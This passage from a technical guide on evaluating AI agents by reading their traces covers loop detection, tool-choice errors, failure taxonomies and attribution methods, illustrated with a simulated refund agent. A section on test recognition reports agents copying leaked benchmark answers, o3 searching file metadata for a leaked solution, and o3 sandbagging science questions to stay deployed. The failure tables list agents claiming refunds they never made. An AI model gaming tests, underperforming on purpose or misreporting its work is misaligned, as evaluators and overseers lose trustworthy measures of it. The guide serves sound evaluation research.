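The last row describes a fault the agent did not cause. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a τ-bench scaffold that gives the agent worked examples. An automated search of the traces found a data leak, and the researchers had to discard all the results from that scaffold after paying for the runs.

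The refund agent can't browse the web or open files, but its simulated tools could still leak an answer. Suppose the shop's test database has a column called `expected_result`, and `get_order` returns the whole row. The agent would see "decline" next to the kettle's delivery date. The shop can check for such leaks by searching all tool results for fields that the real tool doesn't return.

A shortcut found in some traces may not have raised the score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how often it occurs in passed and failed runs, because a shortcut that appears almost only in failures can't have inflated the score much. To measure its effect, testers can block the shortcut and run the same tasks again. Trying a shortcut may still matter when it doesn't affect the score. In one of METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 looked for a solution that had leaked into a file's metadata and didn't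 find it, but a company might still hesitate to give that agent access to its files.

### When an agent recognizes a test

Some agents notice that they are in a test, and this can change what they do. Noticing raised the scores of the web agents that copied published answers. Kirgis and colleagues report that, in their reasoning, these agents described what they had found as "a benchmark for testing AI systems" before using it.

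An agent can also deliberately do badly on a test, which testers call sandbagging. In 2025, the safety organization Apollo Research found cases in which o3 did this on science questions so that it would remain in deployment. In its reasoning, o3 wrote that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions.

These examples show that recognizing a test can affect results in either direction, but not how often or by how much. They also involve models that newer ones have replaced. A scanner that searches for remarks about tests can't measure this either, because an agent may suspect a test without saying so, or mention one without changing its behavior.

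The shop can measure the effect on its own agent by running two versions of Ruth's scenario that differ only in how artificial they look. In the original, her email address ends in "example.com", which is reserved for examples, and she may be the only customer in the database. The second version could give her an ordinary address and add a few thousand other customers. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds the kettle in 10 of 100 runs of the artificial version and 25 of 100 runs of the realistic one. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 25, so the original test probably makes the agent look more careful than it is. A larger database could also affect the agent in other ways, so the shop should then change one clue at a time.

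### Whether a well-built test needs trace reading

Kirgis and colleagues argue for reading traces because test designers can't foresee every route to a high score, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. They accept, in theory, the objection that the faults described here are simply errors in test design, and that the score would be enough if designers wrote correct answers, clear instructions and sound graders.

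A second expert checking the tasks against the policy could have caught many of τ-bench's faults before any agent ran, so stricter review would reduce the need to read traces. But it is much harder to anticipate that an agent will look for a bug's fix in the project's later history, or search the web for the test itself. Someone has to notice such a shortcut in a trace before a designer can block it.

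Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark's purpose is to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. This is their answer to another objection, that only results matter and so an agent that finds an unexpected way to succeed has shown real ability. Copying a fix from a project's history won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Scores also count all failures equally, although a coding agent that makes a syntax error does far less harm than one that deletes a branch of the project. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card on the airline tasks.

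The most practical objection to reading traces at scale is that it requires judging models, which make mistakes, and that the money might be better spent on more tasks or runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Their audit supports this only in part. The judging models found 23 and 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, but between a quarter and a third of their flags were wrong when compared with the manual review, so people still had to check them.

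Running a scenario more times makes its score more precise, but it can't correct a faulty test. If the shop had run the $164 lamp scenario 100 times with the original grader, the new model could have escalated correctly every time and still scored zero.

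## Recognising loops, wrong tool choices and other recurring failures

Once the shop has ruled out a fault in the test, it can sort the remaining failures by what the agent did wrong. Many agents fail in the same few ways: they repeat themselves, pick the wrong tool, stop too early or report doing something they haven't done. The shop needs to define each failure precisely enough that two readers, or a reader and a program, would find the same cases.

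### What counts as a loop

An agent is in a loop when it repeats its actions without learning anything new or bringing the task closer to completion. It may also repeat actions for good reason, such as to poll a tool (call it at intervals until the answer changes), retry a call that timed out, or search again with different words.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop if the agent has already made the same call in this run and gets exactly the same result. A program can apply this rule without any judgement, but the rule ignores why the agent repeated the call. In the timeout test, the careful agent calls `get_order` again after `issue_refund` times out, to avoid refunding Ruth twice. If the refund never went through, the order looks the same as before, so the rule counts this check as a loop.

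*TIDE* (2026) defines a loop more strictly. It calls a return to an earlier state a cycle, and counts a loop only when the agent immediately repeats the same cycle. Going back once can be useful, for instance to try another route.

### A detection algorithm

The shop can combine the two ideas:

```
WINDOW = 20      # how many calls to look back over
ROUNDS = 3       # how often a cycle must occur in a row

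for each tool call in the trace:
    if the customer has written since the last call:
        clear history

    call   = tool name + arguments in standard form
    result = tool result without timestamps or request numbers
    state  = fingerprint of the database after the call
    add (call, result, state) to history

    recent = last WINDOW entries of history
    if the new entry also occurs earlier in recent:
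        mark "repeat"
    for length = 1 to 6:
        if the last ROUNDS blocks of this length are identical:
            mark "loop"
```

The standard form removes differences that don't matter to the tool, such as spacing, the order of the arguments, or the "#" in "#1041". A fingerprint is a short code computed from the data, and it changes when the data change. The algorithm clears the history when Ruth writes, because a new message can be a good reason to look something up again. The detector in OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, likewise analyses only events after the last user message.

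Each part of the comparison prevents a different mistake. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that compares only tool names and arguments over the last 20 calls. It catches a stuck agent within three repetitions, but unless it also compared results, it would flag an agent that polls a tool and gets a new answer each time. Comparing state matters when an agent adds three lamps to a basket one at a time, because each call returns the same confirmation but the basket changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests intervening when an agent's state hasn't changed for several steps, but if the shop applied this to its database alone, it would flag any agent that made several useful lookups in a row.

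### The algorithm on a refund trace

In this run, Ruth has given her email address and asked for her money back for the lamp. The agent never changes the database.

| Step | Call | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer("ruth.petersen@example.com")` | Orders 1041 and 1018 | |
| 2 | `get_order("1041")` | Lamp, $64, delivered 3 June 2026, no refund | |
| 3 | `get_policy()` | The refund rules | |
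| 4 | `get_order("#1041")` | Same as step 2 | Repeat |
| 5 | `get_policy()` | Same as step 3 | Repeat |
| 6 | `get_order("1041")` | Same as step 2 | Repeat |
| 7 | `get_policy()` | Same as step 3 | Repeat, loop |

After step 3, the agent has everything it needs to refund the lamp. A detector that compares each call only with the one before it would find nothing, because no two neighbouring calls are the same. The test for cycles of length two finds three identical pairs at step 7. OpenHands has a different threshold for each pattern: four identical results from the same action, three errors from the same action, or six rounds of two alternating steps. Lower thresholds save time and money but produce more false alarms.

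The algorithm raises a false alarm when an agent waits for a payment. Suppose the agent refunds the lamp and then calls `get_order` every 20 seconds. The first three calls return "pending" and the fourth returns "refunded". The algorithm marks a loop because the first three entries are identical. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a similar detector. According to its documentation, users who get false alarms should raise the thresholds or switch off the detector responsible. The shop could instead allow repeated lookups of a pending refund for a few minutes. It also has to let the simulated clock run. If the clock stays at 10:00, the refund stays pending however often the agent checks, and the test itself creates a real loop.

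The algorithm can also miss a loop. Suppose an agent escalates the kettle and then keeps doing so:

- `escalate("1018", "customer requests an exception")`
- `escalate("1018", "Ruth would like an exception to the 30-day rule")`
- `escalate("1018", "exception request for a kettle")`

The arguments differ, and each call adds a record to the staff's queue, so the state differs too. OpenRouter offers a detector that ignores differences in how arguments are ordered or formatted, but according to its documentation, it doesn't catch loops with changing inputs. The shop can leave the reason and the queue out of the comparison for `escalate`, so that three escalations of one order match. But it would then get a false alarm whenever an agent was right to escalate an order again. Loops are harder to detect with a search tool, because its only argument may be free text. A model then has to judge whether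 several queries are for the same thing, and the shop has to validate that model like any other scanner.

### Why agents loop and how much it matters

One cause of loops is that the agent no longer has a record of what it did. Chen and colleagues took 300 points from runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and had it choose its next action with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Scaffolds remove such records when they shorten a long conversation. On CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the scaffold summarized anything beyond 4,096 tokens. But in about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its input, so the tester has to check the exact input before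 concluding that the scaffold caused the loop.

Stronger models also loop. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped in 34.0% of runs with its full history and 47.1% of runs in which the scaffold summarized its history at a limit of 1,400 tokens. Few deployed agents have to work within such tight limits, so the higher figures are a poor guide to what the shop should expect. A run also counts as looping if it contains a single repeat. By contrast, *TIDE* measures the share of all actions that belong to immediately repeated cycles, and that share was close to zero for the largest models it tested, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 30 of 100 runs each contain one repeat among 30 calls, the first measure gives 30% and the second at most 1%.

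Runs with loops fail more often. In Chen and colleagues' tests with summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. However, a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure. Training a model not to loop gives better evidence of whether loops cause failures. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had later broken each loop over the repeated one. Its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The smaller model would probably have failed most of those tasks anyway, while loops seem to have caused some of the larger model's failures.

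Some repetition is harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which tested agents on investigation tasks, found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful traces and 59% of its failed ones. When a trace is flagged for a loop, the shop should read it, but use the grader's result to decide whether the run passed.

Other loops come from the program around the model. A scaffold might, for example, send an answer back for correction until it passes a check, with no limit on attempts. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches an agent's code for such unbounded loops without running it, and applies it to 6,549 software projects. The tool can find loops that no test has triggered. When the model itself is stuck in a loop, a reminder may be enough to end it. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a scaffold that detects repeated calls and tells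 the model to summarize its results, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases.

### What makes a tool choice wrong

A call can differ from the reference solution and still be acceptable. After finding Ruth's record, for example, the agent may look up the lamp or read the policy first. The acceptable next actions at each decision point are those that break no rule and make sense given what the agent knows so far. A tool choice is wrong if none of them uses that tool.

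An agent that refunds the lamp before looking up the order has made a wrong choice, even though the lamp turns out to qualify, because the agent didn't know that yet. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes the formal definition of an acceptable trace as an open problem. But the shop has only five tools and a short policy, so it can list the acceptable actions by hand.

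Several other errors look similar in a summary of the run but need different fixes.

| Error | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent escalates the $64 lamp instead of refunding it | No acceptable action at that point uses this tool |
| Wrong arguments | It calls `issue_refund("1041", 46)` | The tool is acceptable, but the arguments contradict an earlier result or message |
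| Needless call | It reads the policy again just before declining the kettle | It already has the information, and nothing could have changed |
| Missing call | It tells Ruth that it has refunded the lamp but never calls `issue_refund` | Every acceptable action was a call, and the agent wrote a message instead |
| Misread result | `get_order` returns 1 May, and the agent tells Ruth that the kettle arrived 26 days ago | The call and its result are correct, but the next step contradicts the result |

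hamel.dev recommends separate checks for the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the state afterwards. It adds that a valid call can still be wrong if the user didn't approve the action or the agent skipped a required check.

The same wrong refund can belong to different failure categories. If the agent refunds the kettle before it has seen the delivery date, it has chosen the wrong tool, because it should have looked up the order first. If it has seen the date but miscounts the days, it has misread a result. If it counts 45 days correctly but issues the refund because Ruth asks for an exception, it has broken a rule it was given. The final database is identical in all three cases, so a reviewer needs the trace to tell them apart.

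### Measuring tool choice

To measure how well the agent uses `escalate`, the shop labels 200 decision points from its traces. It leaves out points where escalating is optional, such as Ruth's request for an exception.

| | `escalate` was the right tool | `escalate` was the wrong tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent called it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Agent didn't call it | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

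The precision is 30/50, or 60%, and the recall is 30/40, or 75%. The agent escalates 20 requests that it should have handled itself, and fails to escalate ten that the staff should have seen. Which error is worse depends on the shop. A needless escalation takes a few minutes of someone's time, while a missed one might mean that the agent paid out $164 without approval.

These figures cover only the choice of tool. If three of the 30 correct escalations name the wrong order, only 27 of the 50 calls (54%) are fully correct. The shop also can't get its total errors by adding up separate tables for each tool, because some mistakes would be counted twice. When the agent escalates a lamp order it should have refunded, the mistake appears as a wrong call in the `escalate` table and as a missing call in the `issue_refund` table.

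Missing calls are worth counting separately, because in one set of CRM-Agent-Bench runs, missing or unrepeated calls were the sole cause of about one failure in seven.

### Errors that start in the tool descriptions

The model chooses a tool largely from its name and description, so a poor description can produce the same mistake again and again. Suppose that in 12 of the 20 wrong escalations, the customer had received a damaged item. The descriptions might explain why:

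| Tool | Original description | Revised description |
|---|---|---|
| `escalate` | Use for problems with an order. | Passes a refund over $100, or a request for an exception, to a member of staff. |
| `issue_refund` | Processes a return. | Pays back the price of an order, up to $100, whether or not the customer returns the item. |

A broken lamp is a problem with an order, and Ruth hasn't offered to return it, so the original tool descriptions point to the wrong tool. The shop can test this explanation by changing only the descriptions and running the same scenarios again. If the wrong escalations of damaged items fall from 12 to 2, the descriptions caused most of them.

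Overlapping tools cause similar trouble. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `track_order` with the same description as `get_order`, "Returns information about an order". Only `get_order` returns the delivery date. An agent that picks `track_order` learns that the kettle has arrived but not when, and may guess the date. The shop can fix this by stating in each description what the tool returns and when to use the other one, or by merging the two.

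### Other recurring failures

| Failure | Example | Signal in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Premature stopping | The agent refunds the lamp and closes the chat before Ruth has had an answer about the kettle | The agent ended the run itself, with part of the request still open and no limit reached |
| Unsupported claim of success | It writes "I've refunded your $64" | No earlier tool result confirms the refund |
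| Lost constraint | Ruth says she wants money, not a voucher, and ten messages later it offers her a voucher | An earlier message contains the constraint, and a later action breaks it |
| Unused error message | `issue_refund` returns "amount must be positive", and the agent sends the same amount again | An identical call, or an unrelated one, follows an error that explained what to change |

Fixing loops can make agents stop too soon. Chen and colleagues examined 250 points at which Qwen3-8B had been looping. The model ended the task at 3.6% of these points before it was trained to avoid loops, and at 24.0% afterwards. Some of the answers it gave when it stopped may have been correct, but a tester who counts only loops wouldn't notice the wrong ones.

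A scanner for unsupported claims has to look for a successful result. Neither an `issue_refund` call that returned an error nor a refund the agent only planned in its reasoning supports the agent's statement. For a lost constraint, the tester should check whether Ruth's message was still in the model's input when the agent offered the voucher.

An agent that ignores an error message may be careless, and if it ignores the same message three times, it is also in a loop. The shop can give such a trace both labels. Finding which of several mistakes decided the outcome is a separate task.

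### MAST and TRAIL

Two lists of failure types have become common starting points. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which covers systems of several agents working together. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers single agents as well.

| | MAST | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers derived it | From patterns they found in 150 traces | Mostly from problems that earlier papers had described |
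| Categories | 14, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result | 20, grouped under reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination |
| What gets a label | The whole trace | A single step |
| Agreement between people | Cohen's kappa of 0.88 | Reviewers changed the labels of 5% to 6% of steps |
| Frequent failures | Repeated steps, 15.7% of all failures | Wrong formatting and ignored instructions, together 42% of 841 errors |
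| How well models applied it | o1 reached a kappa of 0.77 with examples in its prompt and 0.58 without | Gemini 2.5 Pro got both category and step right 18% of the time on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks |

A low rate of changes to TRAIL's labels is weaker evidence of agreement than a high kappa. Kappa compares people's labels, whereas TRAIL's reviewers went through 63 traces and revised the existing labels where they saw a mistake. Only 29% of the steps in the collection contain any error, so a reviewer could leave most labels unchanged without much thought.

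The models' results aren't comparable either, because o1 only had to decide which MAST failures a trace contained, while the models tested on TRAIL also had to find the step where each failure occurred, in traces that were sometimes too long for them to take in. The models tested on TRAIL did especially badly on some categories that matter to the shop. Most had an F1 between 0 and 0.08 for wrong tool choices, although o3 reached 0.53, and nearly all scored 0 for failures to keep track of earlier information. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but the shop would still have to check them against its own labels.

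The categories also overlap. In one TRAIL trace, the agent writes that it will call its search assistant, but its code only prints the request. Deshpande and colleagues label this a tool selection error. It would also fit MAST's category for a mismatch between reasoning and action, and it is a missing call by the definitions above.

### Why frequencies don't transfer

It would be convenient if the shop could look up the most common failures and fix those first. But the same model can have very different problems on different tasks, as the loop rates in *TIDE* show:

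| Model | Grid navigation | Sudoku | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 22.5% | 0.3% | 36.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 35.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tests on only the first three would have suggested that Phi-4-reasoning hardly ever loops. Models also differ on the same tasks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* counted 86 cases of repeated steps for gpt-oss-120b and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. In Cemri and colleagues' data, the shares vary between multi-agent systems.

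Test setup also affects how often each failure appears. To get more errors from their coding agent, Deshpande and colleagues limited the length of its output and used prompts that forced it to explore. These additions gave the agent more instructions to ignore, which may explain part of TRAIL's high share of ignored instructions.

Percentages can also have different denominators. Cemri and colleagues attribute 44% of all failures to system design. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used their categories and judging prompt with a newer model as the judge, and reports that 88% of conversations had at least one such failure. A conversation can have several labels, and the tasks, agents and judge also differed, so the two numbers don't show that system design has become a bigger problem. Even when given the same outputs and definitions, the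 judging models in *MAESTRO* (2026) disagreed about the detailed causes of failure.

Even for one agent, the measured failure rate depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose the refund agent loops in 20% of runs with a pending payment and 2% of other runs. Its overall loop rate is 3.8% if a tenth of the scenarios involve pending payments and 11% if half of them do.

Measuring each type of failure as a share of all failures can mislead the shop after it fixes one type. Suppose 60 of its 400 runs fail, 30 from loops, 20 from wrong tool choices and 10 from premature stops. If the shop fixes the loops and those 30 runs then pass, wrong tool choices rise from 33% of failures to 67%, although there are still 20 of them. The shop should report each type as a share of all runs instead, because wrong tool choices then stay at 5%.

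## Finding the step that caused a failure and confirming the fix

Failure attribution means identifying the step, and where relevant the component, that caused a run to fail. Knowing the type of failure isn't enough to locate that step, because a trace can contain several mistakes, and the one that ruined the result may come long before anything looks wrong.

### First error, decisive error and visible failure

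In one version of Ruth's scenario, the kettle arrived on 20 May, 26 days before the conversation, so the agent should refund both items. In this run it refunds only the lamp:

| Step | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent misspells Ruth's email address, and `find_customer` returns "not found" | First error |
| 2 | It corrects the spelling and gets both order numbers | Recovery |
| 3 | It reads the policy | |
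| 4 | It looks up both orders. The kettle's delivery date is 20 May. | |
| 5 | It writes itself a note: "Lamp delivered 3 June, kettle delivered 2 May" | Decisive error |
| 6 | It refunds $64 for the lamp | |
| 7 | Ruth asks about the kettle, and the agent calculates that 44 days have passed since 2 May | Carries the error forward |
| 8 | It tells Ruth that the kettle is past the 30-day limit | Failure becomes visible |

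At step 8, the agent applied the refund policy correctly to a wrong date, but someone who looked only at that step might conclude that it doesn't understand the policy. Later steps can also look worse than the error that caused them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then tried repeatedly to recover, without success. Scoring each step separately tends to identify one of those attempts as the cause of the failure.

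Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the usual definition of a decisive error in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one. Step t is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0. If several steps qualify, only the earliest counts. Without that rule, the last step would often count too. For example, replacing the refusal in step 8 with a refund also makes the run pass.

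The definition doesn't specify how the run continues after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the misspelling in step 1 decisive, because an agent that corrected it and then did everything right would pass. If the agent continues as it normally would, correcting the spelling doesn't help, and step 5 is the earliest step whose correction would make the run pass.

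### Several causes and chances to recover

Suppose Ruth asks for an exception, and the agent looks up the kettle again. It now reads the date correctly but miscounts the 26 days as 36 and refuses again. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. Here the miscount is that failure, because the new lookup corrected the date. Step 5 still meets the definition of a decisive error, because a correct note would have led to a refund before Ruth had to ask. The two definitions also give different answers for real traces. In one trace, Barke and colleagues found that the system had recovered from the labelled error by passing the work to another agent, and failed only after it invented a file path.

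Sometimes no single correction is enough. If the agent had also noted the limit as 14 days, correcting only the date or only the limit would still leave the kettle too old. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right outcome. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite case, in which different edits could each repair the same run alone. Ruth's agent would probably have passed with either a correct note or a fresh lookup just before the refusal.

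This ambiguity affects the data that researchers use to test attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and considered 14 uncertain. In seven of those 14, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

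### Asking a model to read the trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a model as the judge. It can read the whole trace at once, go through it step by step until it sees a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half contains the error. These were the results with GPT-4o in 2025, when the judge didn't know the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Exact step, 126 generated traces | Exact step, 58 hand-crafted traces |
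|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| By halves | 16.6% | 6.9% |

"Generated" and "hand-crafted" refer to how the agent systems were built. The generated systems' traces have at most ten steps, so a random guess is often right, and all three methods did worse than guessing. The hand-crafted system's traces have up to 130 steps.

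In the refund run, a step-by-step judge may wrongly stop at the misspelling in step 1. A judge that works by halves may correctly choose steps 5 to 8, but it then no longer has step 4, which contains the evidence that "2 May" is wrong. Reading the whole trace avoids both problems, but models often overlook details in long texts. This method correctly named the responsible agent most often, in just over half of the cases.

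Small changes to the prompt can help a lot. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a reminder of the annotators' instructions, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-crafted set from 6% to 24% when it read the whole trace. A newer model doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Defa* (October 2026), Deng, Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-Max on all 184 traces. It found the exact step in 37.5% of them when it searched by repeatedly halving the trace, but in only 15.8% when it read the whole trace.

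### Checking steps against constraints

AgentRx, the system that Barke and colleagues built, gives the judge evidence to work with. Applied to the refund run, it would work like this:

1. A converter puts the trace into a standard format with numbered steps.
2. A model writes general constraints from the tool descriptions and the policy. One might be that the agent may refuse a refund as too late only if more than 30 days have passed since delivery.
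3. At each step, the model adds constraints based on the task and the trace so far. After step 4, one would be that any delivery date the agent gives for the kettle must be 20 May.
4. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. A program checks assertions about structured data, and a model checks the rest.
5. The system records every violation with its evidence. Here it would record the wrong date in step 5 and the refusal in step 8.
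6. A judging model reads the trace, the violations and a checklist of questions about nine types of failure. It chooses the first step whose evidence explains the failure, here step 5. It can disregard a violation if the context justifies the agent's action.

To test AgentRx, Barke and colleagues collected 170 failed runs from four sources. Annotators spent a total of 62.5 hours marking every failure in each run and then choosing the critical one. The table compares AgentRx, with GPT-5 as its judge, to GPT-5 judging without the constraints or the checklist.

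| Source of the failed runs | Runs | Exact step, judge alone | Exact step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail tasks | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, which handles cloud-service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One, which does web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Nine types of task from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The gain on τ-bench is about five runs out of 39. The last column also somewhat overstates the results, because it shows the best of several configurations for each source. For Flash, the best configuration used the checklist without any constraints. Half of Flash's traces also have three steps or fewer, which makes the exact step easier to find. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75%, but their baseline is an adapted version of the Who&When method, which found 18.8% of the steps on τ-bench.

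The constraints can also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps accordingly. Instead of that mistake, AgentRx blamed a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. AgentRx also costs more, which matters if the shop has many failures to diagnose. Its cheaper version cost $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

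### Following an error through the trace

FALAT, from Rafi and colleagues, tries to separate the source of an error from the steps that pass it on. It first works out how the task should go without looking at the agent's intermediate steps, because an agent's reasoning can be consistent and still rest on a mistake. It then picks out suspicious steps and labels the links between them. In the refund run, step 2 corrects step 1, so step 1 is no longer a candidate. Steps 7 and 8 build on step 5, so step 5 is the more likely source. Finally, a model judges whether correcting each of the top three candidates would have led to the right outcome.

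Deng and colleagues' DeFA maps which steps use information from which earlier ones, then traces where each suspicious step got its information and what later steps did with it. When Deng and colleagues removed these links from the final decision but kept the same steps and evidence, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, which suggests the links themselves help the judge.

Two other recent methods look for the origin of an error. SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) scores each step using a model's internal representations, then shifts blame to earlier steps according to how strongly the model attended to them when processing later ones. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces an error back from a user's complaint, or from the failed result if nobody complained.

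| Study | Test data | Exact step | Strongest rival in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues | Who&When, generated | 46.0% | 37.3% (CHIEF) |
| Rafi and colleagues | Who&When, hand-crafted | 29.1% | 17.0% (CHIEF) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Who&When, generated | 44.4% | 32.5% (CHIEF) |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Half of Who&When, generated | 47.6% | 39.7% (ErrorProbe) |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Half of Who&When, hand-crafted | 34.5% | 21.8% (ErrorProbe) |
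| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 traces | 52.7% | 43.5% (ErrorProbe) |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text traces | 80.3% | 72.0% (CockpitHAT) |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the studies used different judging models and small samples. CHIEF's accuracy on the generated traces ranges from 17% to 37% depending on the study and the model. On the 58 hand-crafted traces, the difference between 29.1% and 17.0% is about seven traces.

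*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as a set of 12,326 failures with known causes, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. A judge that simply read the whole trace found about 70% of the errors in the text sample, compared with 18% on Who&When. Long traces are still difficult for every method. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of the Who&When traces with 33 steps or more.

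But inserted errors can be hard to find. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, created AgentErrata, a set of 303 failures made in a similar way. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, a judge that read the whole trace found 2% to 4% of the errors, while their own system, AgentScope, found 28% to 31%. AgentScope checks a trace for ten types of failure, then chooses the one that best explains the outcome. The inserted errors belong to the same ten types, which probably helps it. On Who&When with GPT-5.1, AgentScope did no better than a judge that went step by step. Bi and colleagues explain that Who&When usually labels the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the one with the greatest effect.

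### Changing a step and continuing the run

All the methods above produce explanations, which can be convincing but wrong. To show that a step caused a failure, a tester also needs to know what would have happened if that step had been different, which the trace doesn't record. FALAT and SIRCA ask a model to judge whether a correction would have worked. A tester can check this directly by restoring the run to the suspected step, changing that step and letting the agent continue.

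DoVer does this automatically. It divides a run into separate attempts at the task and suggests which step in each may have caused the failure. It then edits an instruction or plan at that step and continues the run from there three times. The explanation counts as validated if at least two continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agent carries out the edit but gets no closer to success. For example, DoVer attributed one failure to an agent's inability to find a file and instructed the agent to open it. The agent did so and still failed, because it had already opened that file in the original run.

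Many of these tests are inconclusive. Of 99 edits to failed runs on a set of assistant tasks, 16 were validated, 5 partly validated and 21 refuted. The other 57 gave no clear result, often because the agent couldn't do what the edit required. For example, one edit by DoVer required a web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDFs. DoVer could then repair three of the inconclusive cases.

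DoVer's validation rule doesn't include a comparison with unchanged runs. If the agent had a 30% chance of succeeding from that point anyway, a useless edit would still pass the test 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). Also continuing the run from the same state without the edit would provide the missing comparison. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes a similar control. It restores the run and compares the changed action with the original one, which serves as a placebo.

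For the refund run, the shop saves the complete state just after step 5. It then continues the run from that state 20 times with the note unchanged and 20 times with "2 May" corrected to "20 May".

| Note in the saved state | Runs that passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Kettle delivered 2 May" | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| "Kettle delivered 20 May" | 15 of 20 | 75% |

The difference is 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 35 to 81. If the date made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments. The two unchanged runs that passed are worth reading, because the agent may have looked up the order again before refusing. The five corrected runs that failed must have another cause, so the wrong date explains most but not all of this failure.

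The edit should change only the suspected cause. If the corrected note also said "refund the kettle", the experiment would no longer test the date alone. The shop could add a third group of runs with the note reworded but the date still wrong. If those runs also pass more often, the rewording itself is having an effect.

A single successful rerun would have shown very little, because one continuation in ten passed even with the wrong date. A successful rerun from step 1 would be even weaker evidence, because the agent might not misread the date again. If it misreads the date in 10% of runs, a useless fix would seem to prevent the mistake nine times out of ten.

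### From the cause to a fix

The experiment shows that the wrong date led to the refusal, but not how to stop the agent from misreading dates. The shop could tell the agent to look up an order again before refusing a refund, or have `get_order` return the number of days since delivery. Suppose it changes both the real and simulated versions of `get_order`. It then has to check three things.

The shop first checks whether the original failure is gone by running the scenario repeatedly from the beginning and counting how often the agent gets the kettle's age wrong. If the old version made this mistake in 10% of runs, 20 clean runs are not enough to confirm the fix, because the old version would have a 12% chance of producing the same result (0.9²⁰). With 29 clean runs, that chance falls below 5%.

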